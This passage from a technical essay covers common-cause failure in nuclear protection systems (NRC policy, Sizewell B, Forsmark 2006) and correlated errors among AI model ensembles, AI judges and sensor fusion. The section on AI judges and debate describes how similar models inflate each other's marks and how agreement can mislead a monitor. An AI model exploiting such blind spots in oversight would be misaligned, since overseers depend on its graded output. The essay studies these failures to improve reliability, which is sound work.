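|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature computers | Lost | Works | The pressure signal |
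| Pressure computers | Works | Lost | The temperature signal |
| Voting computers that receive both signals | Lost | Lost | Only a separate backup or the operators |

In the first two cases, the design already has enough diversity if the temperature and pressure computers are different enough not to fail together. In the third, adding sensors would not help, because their signals would go through the same failed computers. The designer could add a separate trip circuit that does not use those computers.

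Operators can serve as the backup only if the failure leaves them with the information and controls they need, and with enough time to understand the problem, act, and correct any likely mistakes. Preckshot quotes an assessment of a pressurised-water reactor in which a failure of the programmable controllers would have disabled both the automatic and the manual signals for emergency cooling. The Commission's fourth point requires independent controls because a button wired through the failed equipment does not provide a second means of protection.

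The analyst also looks for failures that both create an emergency and disable the response to it. If the control and protection systems share a water-level sensor that reads too high, the control system may reduce the water supply while the protection system detects no shortage.

An applicant that finds a gap can change the design or justify leaving it alone, so the method does not necessarily lead to a second protection system. Its conclusions depend on judgements about which failures are credible and which blocks are truly different. A mistake in the accident analysis could affect both the primary system and its backup.

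### Branch Technical Position 7-19 and the 2023 decision

The NRC's staff turned the four points into Branch Technical Position 7-19, guidance for its own reviewers. By its eighth revision, the guidance allowed less demanding checks for less important systems. If a system had little effect on safety, the applicant could argue qualitatively that a shared failure was sufficiently unlikely. For the most important systems, the 1993 policy still required a diverse means of protection if a shared failure could disable a safety function.

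The industry wanted more freedom, and in April 2022 its US trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a white paper on changing the policy. That August, the NRC's executive director asked the commissioners to expand the policy. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), also known as SECY-22-0076, proposed letting applicants use estimates of risk and rely on measures other than diversity to prevent a shared failure or limit its effects.

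Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to be confident in any estimate of how often digital common-cause failures occur. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore still not approve a numerical argument that good design had made such failures rarer. The applicant would instead use a deliberately high failure probability and calculate how much the failure could add to the plant's overall risk.

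Suppose a plant needs a digital safety function once in 10,000 years, and operators could do the same job by hand nine times out of ten. If the software failed on every demand, the failures would lead to core damage about once in 100,000 years. Reviewers would compare this added risk with the NRC's general guidance on acceptable risk. If it was small enough, the plant would not need an automatic backup, even without a claim that the software was reliable.

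The commissioners approved the change in May 2023. The NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) lists their edits, including one that lets applicants combine realistic accident analysis with risk estimates. The plant must still have a diverse backup if a shared failure would add significantly to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

On the fourth point, the commissioners went further than their staff had recommended. The Nuclear Energy Institute had wanted to apply risk estimates to the manual controls too. Dorman considered this impractical, because without independent controls the operators could not take over from failed computers. The commissioners nevertheless let applicants propose a different approach if the plant would have "a commensurate level of safety", according to the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications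 Involving Digital I&C Systems*. This could matter for new kinds of reactor, some of which may not have a conventional control room.

The commissioners gave the staff a year to finish the new guidance, and the staff issued the ninth revision of the Branch Technical Position in May 2024. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains that, except for a few simple designs, engineers cannot fully test digital systems or know every way they might fail. Redundant divisions may be vulnerable to a shared failure if they have identical requirements, identical software or hidden interactions. A shared failure can also start equipment when it isn't needed, so reviewers consider false actions as well as missing ones.

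The guidance also mentions a method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns reviewers not to rely on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method. Beta-factor scoring tables have not been benchmarked either.

### A second system without computers

British regulators took a stricter approach with Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk. A minister told Parliament that its computerised primary protection system covered every fault the designers considered, and that a non-computerised secondary system covered the more frequent ones (Hansard, 1989). Each system had four channels and a two-out-of-four vote.

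The secondary system did not need to cover the rarest faults because an accident without protection requires both a plant fault and a failure of the protection system. With no secondary system and a primary system that fails on one demand in 10,000, a plant fault that occurs once in ten years will coincide with a protection failure about once in 100,000 years. A plant fault that occurs once in 10,000 years will do so only once in 100 million years.

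British inspectors have generally treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone could justify for a computer-based safety system. Testers would need about 46,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure to support that figure with 99 per cent confidence. That much testing is feasible, unlike the testing needed to support the aviation target.

Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell \`B´ reactor protection system*, reported that both protection systems met their reliability requirements. The common-mode failure rate that analysts assigned to each system, not its random failure rate, limited the reliability they could claim for it. The final figure therefore depended mainly on judgement, however accurately engineers could predict the failure of individual parts.

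According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the British inspectorate required an acceptable safety case before it would let the operator use the primary system's software, even though the plant also had a secondary system.

The same issue returned with the EPR, a large European reactor design whose main control and protection systems both use computers. British regulators raised a formal issue about its control architecture in April 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its designers added a non-computerised safety system to their safety report in March 2011, according to the revision history in EDF Energy's *PCSR* (2012). This system has its own equipment platform, UNICORN, separate from the two that the computerised systems use, according to a later chapter of the *PCSR*. The EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland also has a hard-wired backup.

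The US policy allows a second computer system as the backup if it is different enough from the first. A non-computerised backup rules out a shared software fault, but it can still share sensors, power supplies or a mistaken accident analysis with the primary system. The international standard IEC 62340 sets requirements for dealing with common-cause failure in nuclear control systems.

### Whether a diverse backup is worth having

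Industry argues first that slow approval of digital equipment may keep older, less dependable equipment in service. Dorman agreed that digital equipment can make a plant more reliable and safer. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists software common-cause failure and time-consuming regulatory reviews among the barriers to adopting digital instrumentation. Some companies also found the guidance hard to follow. In comments the NRC published with its replies, one objected that the process for deciding a system's importance was confusing and conflicted with other industry practice. The staff accepted part of that group of comments.

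The backup can also cause problems. Suppose a plant has one real demand a year, and its primary system fails on one demand in 10,000. A backup that works 99 per cent of the time would prevent about one missed trip in 10,000 years. If it also caused a false trip every 20 years, the plant would have about 500 unnecessary shutdowns for each missed trip prevented. That could still be worthwhile, since a missed trip might lead to a severe accident, but each false trip disturbs the plant and can lead to other equipment failures. The Space Shuttle's first launch attempt showed that a link between a primary program and its backup can create a new fault.

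Regulators reply that the industry cannot show software is reliable enough to do without a backup. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software, and that existing studies of common-cause failure have concentrated on hardware.

An operating record without failures would not settle the argument. If 100 reactors each ran digital protection for 20 years and had one real demand a year, they would provide 2,000 demands. If the system never failed, we could be 99 per cent confident only that it fails less than once in about 430 demands. The British figure is more than 20 times stricter. Routine running adds little evidence, because it rarely produces the combinations of signals that occur in an accident.

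The record for plant electrical systems includes far more failures, though software did not cause most of them. *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (Duchac and Noël, 2011) covers about 120 electrical disturbances at plants around the world, taken mainly from an international database spanning about 24 years. Nearly half involved a loss of power to the circuits that supply safety equipment. Human error was the most common contributing factor, and incorrect or faulty protective devices were also important.

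These electrical protections generally do not use voting. A single device must determine within milliseconds whether to disconnect a circuit. Acting too slowly can let a fault spread through the plant, and acting too readily can disconnect healthy equipment.

None of the events in the international database coincided with another emergency, such as a coolant leak, that would have required the safety equipment. But reporting is voluntary, so the database cannot show how often disturbances occur or how often they disable several divisions. The recorded events are still evidence that engineers have to look for shared causes well beyond software.

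### Forsmark: four trains and one voltage surge

The best-known event in Duchac and Noël's study occurred at the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden on 25 July 2006. The plant had four emergency power trains, A to D, and any two could supply enough power to keep the reactor safe. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply meant to provide uninterrupted power.

At 13:20, workers made a switching error in a high-voltage yard outside the plant that caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the grid, and the voltage inside it surged. According to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training organisation, the surge switched off the battery-backed supplies in trains A and B but not those in C and D.

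All four diesel generators started, but each needed power from its own train's battery-backed supply to connect to the equipment, so the generators in trains A and B ran without supplying any power.

| | Trains A and B | Trains C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed supply | Switched off | Kept working |
| Diesel generator | Started but did not connect | Started and supplied power |
| Reactor instruments | Lost power, which counted as a vote to trip | Kept working |
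| Emergency water pumps | No power | Supplied enough water |
| Control-rod indicators | Not available | Worked |

The loss of power helped shut down the reactor. The protection system treated a channel without power as a vote to trip, and the instruments in trains A and B had lost power by 35 seconds after the short circuit. Those two votes out of four were enough to insert the control rods. Cooling the fuel was harder because pumps cannot run without power. The water level fell to 1.9 metres above the core before the operators restored power to the two trains.

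The operators also lost several screens and could not see the positions of half the control rods. They used the neutron detectors to confirm that the chain reaction had stopped. After 22 minutes they connected power to trains A and B by hand, although Swedish plants are supposed to need no operator action for the first 30 minutes.

Nobody was hurt and the fuel was undamaged. KSU judged that the plant would still have had a good safety margin if all four trains had failed, because operators could have reconnected the normal power supply by hand. If both the diesel generators and the remaining grid connection had been unavailable, operators would have had to restore power within 40 to 60 minutes, and the fuel might have suffered limited damage. After about eight hours without power, the core would very probably have melted.

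The event initially merited level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs up to 7. Swedish authorities raised it to level 2 because of the common-cause failure, according to the event report published by the Laka Foundation.

It is uncertain why the trains behaved differently. KSU thought that small differences in their circuits had probably exposed C and D to a weaker surge. Evertiq's *Nothing wrong with AEG's UPS at Swedish nuclear power plant incident* reported the manufacturer's finding that the battery-backed supplies had worked within their original specification. But KTH, a Swedish technical university, stated in its *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the manufacturer's report did not fully explain why two of the four supplies had failed. Duchac and Noël also list the reason as unknown. If a small difference saved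 trains C and D, a slightly stronger surge might have disabled all four.

The specification was inadequate. KSU reports that the overvoltage protection behaved as expected in tests between 85 and 110 per cent of normal voltage. During the event, the generators' voltage reached 118 per cent, according to Duchac and Noël. As with Ariane 5's inertial units, the equipment worked as its designers had specified, but they had not allowed for the conditions it would meet.

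A second shared mistake made the event worse. In 2005, the plant had replaced a protective device on both main generators. Unlike the old model, the new one needed its three electrical phases connected in the right order, and both new devices were wired incorrectly. Tests after the work did not reveal the mistake. If the devices had worked, the safety circuits would have switched automatically to another grid connection, without needing the diesel generators.

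Forsmark partly supports both sides of the dispute. No software fault caused it, so a separately programmed protection system would not have helped if it had relied on the same batteries. But the event weakens the argument that careful engineering makes diversity unnecessary. The plant had upgraded its equipment gradually, and neither the safety analyses for those changes nor a periodic review revealed the shared weakness.

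Preckshot's method could have revealed this weakness if analysts had applied it to the power supplies. If they had assumed that all four battery-backed supplies failed, they would have found that none of the diesel generators could connect. However, the method covers instrumentation and control equipment, so an assessment limited to software might never have included the batteries.

Engineers at another plant of very similar design had already removed this dependence, but Forsmark's staff probably did not know this. After the event, Forsmark gave the diesel generators a more reliable power supply and made the battery-backed supplies more resistant to surges, according to the European Nuclear Society.

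An international group also studied the wider problem in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009). According to Duchac and Noël, the group recommended that plants have a way to cool the reactor promptly without electrically driven equipment, for example by using steam or gas. A steam-driven pump could keep working through a voltage surge if its controls did not depend on the same electrical supply.

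## Voting among AI models trained on similar data

An ensemble is a group of AI models whose answers a system combines into one, often by majority vote. It works like a set of redundant channels with a voter. Developers use ensembles of language models to answer questions, and engineers have considered ensembles of image-recognition networks for automated driving. The models often come from different companies, but they can still fail together, as can programs that separate teams write from one specification.

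### What the models share

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the same public websites and books, so a widespread mistake can reach all of them. Several developers may start from one base model and train it further in different ways. A developer may also train one model on another's output, which can pass on its mistakes. The models in an ensemble usually receive the same prompt, so an ambiguity or a missing document can affect all of them.

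Buyers often cannot tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models from many companies on multiple-choice questions. When two Meta models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that also handles images. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. When both were wrong, an ensemble containing them would almost always have counted the same wrong answer twice.

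### How many independent models a group is worth

Suppose each of *N* models answers a question correctly with probability *p*. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, each model's score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation ρ between any two models' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are always right and wrong together.

To find the variance of the average score, add the *N* separate variances to the covariances of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), and divide by *N*². The result is

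*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*.

If the models were independent, the variance of their average would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The correlated group's average therefore has the same variance as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent models. For 15 models with ρ = 0.5, this is 15/8, or about two.

| Correlation ρ | 3 models count as | 15 models count as | 1,000 models count as | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
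|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit of 1/ρ resembles the limit of 1/β in the beta-factor model.

However, the formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. It does not give the probability that the majority is right, and two groups with the same accuracy and correlation can produce very different votes.

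Suppose every question has two possible answers. In group A, all the models are right on the same half of the questions, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right on the other half. In group B, each model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest. Within each kind of question, the models err independently. In both groups, a single model is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.25.

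| | One model | Vote of 3 | Vote of 15 | Vote of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Group A | 80% | 82.4% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Group B | 80% | 84.8% | 84.3% | 80% |

Group A keeps improving as models are added because a right answer is more likely than a wrong one even on its hard questions. Most models in Group B get its hard questions wrong, so adding models makes a wrong result on them more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, correlation only slows a majority vote's improvement unless shared causes push the models' accuracy below one half on some questions. Those questions then limit how accurate the vote can become. The same threshold applies to the difficulty function for separately written programs.

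When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. Voting is therefore more likely to fail when models that get the same question wrong also choose the same wrong answer.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, which publish each model's answer to each question. To avoid counting agreement on right answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong:

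| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Pairs choosing the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if each chose a wrong answer at random | 13% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers include wrong options that look plausible. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than the models' training. The cause matters for building more diverse models, but the voter receives the same wrong majority either way.

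On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on their errors about seven percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about eight points more often. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they had the data, architecture and size. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate models may therefore reduce each member's errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

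Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. If their results actually match on 91 per cent, they have covered half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

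(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The researchers refined this calculation to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend does not arise simply because accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, where all models make the same mistake.

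In an October 2026 benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. None had internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

| | Share of questions right |
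|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 |
| At least one of the 15 right | 0.984 |

If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Correlated errors are therefore the main reason it did so much worse, although giving the weakest models the same vote as the strongest also reduced its accuracy.

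In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote among 15 models beat 11 of them and made nearly 40 per cent fewer errors than the average model. The study concludes that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. Finding that model takes a set of relevant questions with known answers, which a user may not have.

They also interpret the figure of 0.984 to mean that the group as a whole knows the answer but no unsupervised voting rule can recover it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

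The models failed some of the hardest questions for reasons that voting could not correct. Two asked about a government resolution whose text the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the training data. One was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues suggest giving the models authoritative sources, which would supply the missing information to all of them.

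### Thirty answers from one model

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to ask one model the same question many times. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the answers differ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much this helps with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

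They divided each error into three parts:

error = μ + *c* + *u*,

where μ is the model's average bias over all questions, *c* is the additional error that all its answers to one question share, and *u* is the random scatter of a single answer. If *A* is the variance of *c* and *B* is the variance of *u*, the average of *N* answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*.

More answers reduce only the last term. In the typical model, *A* made up 91 per cent of the total variance, *A* + *B*. For a given question, the scatter in one answer was almost uncorrelated with the scatter in the next (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03). The answers were therefore independent in the sense that averaging requires, but they were scattered around the wrong value, as thirty readings from one miscalibrated sensor would be.

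Combining 30 answers from one model typically reduced the average error by only 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. If the answers had been scattered around the right value on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent.

Using different models helped somewhat more, but they were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions and removed a common tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining correlation came from similar training text, the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers changed the result only slightly.

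A team that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than separate teams of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model.

They also tested debate, in which models read each other's answers and revise their own. In teams of five copies of one model, three rounds reduced the spread of the answers by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. Letting each copy revise its answer without seeing the others produced at least as large an improvement. As with Byzantine agreement, the exchange increased agreement between the channels without bringing them closer to the truth, so a monitor that treated agreement as evidence of accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy.

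Fortuna and Bertalanič used models of at most 72 billion parameters and switched off their extended reasoning. The largest current models might give more scattered answers or share less error. Even in this study, averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7 per cent on a small set of questions about counting objects in containers, though the typical reduction on that set was 2.1 per cent.

### Models that mark other models' answers

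Developers often use one language model, known as an AI judge, to grade another's answers. The arrangement resembles a command/monitor pair. The judge can detect the other model's mistakes, but may accept those it would make itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on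 the multiple-choice version.

Kim and colleagues examined a simpler arrangement in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose that a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and another model on 70, with both right on 65 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge will mark those nine as right. It will also mark as wrong the five questions that only the other model got right. The model will therefore score 65 + 9 = 74 instead of 70. Judges in the study regularly gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little.

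Choosing a judge from another company reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers, so that users can correct for the bias.

Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The researchers note that their results are correlations, and that proving cause would require a way to make models less similar without also making them worse.

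### Where ensembles do help

Asking one model repeatedly works much better when its errors are random slips. A model solving a long arithmetic problem may make a mistake in a different step each time, so its wrong answers differ while its right answers agree. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which taking the most common of several answers raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They explain that voting does not work when the model lacks a necessary fact, because every attempt fails the same way. That fits the small gains on the Fermi questions.

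The size of the benefit varies. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, report a rise from 74.2 to 80.8 per cent with small models on the same kind of problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes attempts to diversify repeated answers to competition mathematics problems by prompting for different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The prompts did not help, and the accuracy of the underlying model mattered most.

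A system can also examine why the answers differ instead of only counting them. Yang and colleagues built a method that finds the steps where several chains of reasoning diverge and uses another model to judge which branch has better support. It beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65 per cent of the time. The method cannot help if every chain contains the same mistake, and the model that compares the branches may make the same mistake as the majority.

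Choosing models that complement each other also helps. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, had 12 models judge whether proposed answers to medical questions were correct. Picking the most accurate models produced a group of mostly OpenAI models, which made similar errors. The researchers' method picked two OpenAI models and then added strong models from other companies. Its error rate with five models was 16.3 per cent, while the lowest error rate from picking by accuracy was 17.0 per cent. A third method, which put more weight on avoiding models with similar answers, added weak models early and did worse than both.

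The gain is small, given that GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9 per cent in one run. Turkmen and colleagues also calculate a limit that no method of combining the answers can beat. They assume that each model has a hidden score on every question and fails when the score falls below a threshold. If all the models have accuracy α and any two hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited ensemble is

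Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With an accuracy of 80 per cent and the average correlation of 0.55 that Turkmen and colleagues measured, the limit is about 13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one model. This ρ describes the hidden scores and is normally higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it does not belong in the earlier variance formula.

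Reweighting votes can help when one family of models is overrepresented. Suppose an ensemble contains four models from one family and one from each of three others. If the four share a mistake, it wins four votes to three. If the system first combines each family's answers into one vote, the mistake loses three to one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this method in models that answer questions about images. The method helps only if the families differ in size and each is usually right.

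Disagreement is perhaps the most useful signal from an ensemble. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. When all 15 gave the same answer, that answer was therefore right at least 95 per cent of the time, while the vote was right on 84 per cent of all the questions. A lawyer would still have had to check the remaining two-thirds of the questions, on which the models disagreed.

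Two models can provide the same kind of alarm by disagreeing. Suppose that each is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and that the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. Both will be wrong on 120 questions and exactly one will be wrong on 160. If they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both fail, as on the Helm leaderboard, 72 errors will pass unnoticed, compared with 200 from one model and about 24 if the two failed independently. The models will disagree on 208 questions, which a person would have to check. This fail-passive operation is worthwhile if somebody has time to do so.

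### From answering questions to controlling vehicles

Most of these measurements come from exam questions, which differ from control tasks. A steering command is a number, so if one model steers too far left and another too far right, the median of three commands may still be close to correct, but multiple-choice answers have no median. Models in a control system can also receive signals from different sensors, whereas the models in these experiments all read the same question.

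Other differences between answering questions and controlling a vehicle make shared errors more dangerous. A model answers a question once, but a controller sees nearly the same scene many times per second, so a mistake can persist while the vehicle responds to it. A person can spend ten minutes on a disputed legal answer, but when two steering models disagree at motorway speed, the system needs to respond safely and automatically within a second or so.

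The error rates are not comparable either. The models in these tests failed on between a tenth and two-fifths of the questions, while the aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A correlation measured on common errors may be higher or lower for very rare ones. The question-answering studies are good evidence that separate training does not by itself produce independent failures, but their values of ρ are not suitable for calculating the reliability of a flight control system.

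### Perception networks

Experiments with image recognition are closer to automated control. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method of setting their starting values.

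| | Correlation of errors, letters | Correlation of errors, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Each range covers pairs of models with the same or different architectures and starting values. These differences had almost no effect. Training on separate images helped, but both sets came from one collection, so they contained the same kinds of letters and photographs.

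To see what this means for redundancy, suppose that a system fails only if both networks are wrong. If each fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately

ρ*p* + *p*².

With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 0.006. The second network makes the system about 1.7 times more reliable, compared with 100 times if the errors were independent. The correlation has the same effect as β has for hardware.

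The researchers then trained networks with an added penalty for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. The researchers also showed the networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions, as a simple imitation of different sensors. This reduced the correlation more than separate training did, but not nearly enough to treat the errors as independent. These were small networks on simple tasks, and the letter recognisers were wrong about one time in ten. The experiment does not show how a modern driving system would perform with cameras and radar.

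The same paper explains why engineers would like to assume independence. Under its most favourable assumptions, proving directly that a perception system is safe enough for automated driving would take about 1.5 trillion labelled camera images. Two independent systems would need only about 52 million between them, because each could have a much higher failure rate. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise the requirement to at least 15 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as many images as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle with flight software.

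### Camera, radar and lidar

Automated vehicles can combine cameras with radar, which uses radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors work on different physical principles, so the same weather or lighting may affect them differently. For example, low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distance correctly.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this protection can fail when the fault lies between the sensors and the software that combines their data. If data arrive late or an image freezes, the software may combine measurements from different moments. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, a delay of a fifth of a second misplaces an obstacle by six metres. A calibration fault can have a similar effect while every sensor appears healthy. If a camera points one degree further to the side than the software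 expects, a car 50 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres out of place. Giving more weight to whichever sensor seems clearest does not correct this, so the system has to monitor calibration separately.

The rules for choosing between sensors can also discard a correct reading, as the A330's selection logic did on Qantas Flight 72. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes tests of Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera with radar. Openpilot ignored any vehicle ahead when the camera software's confidence was below 50 per cent. In one case, both sensors had correctly located the car ahead, but the confidence then fell to 49.9 per cent. Openpilot disregarded the radar, which was still accurate, and the car it was controlling crashed.

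In another case, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. One radar reading was nearly correct, but the software selected another, from a vehicle in the next lane, because it happened to match the camera's incorrect estimate. The software treated agreement between two different kinds of sensor as evidence that they had detected the same car.
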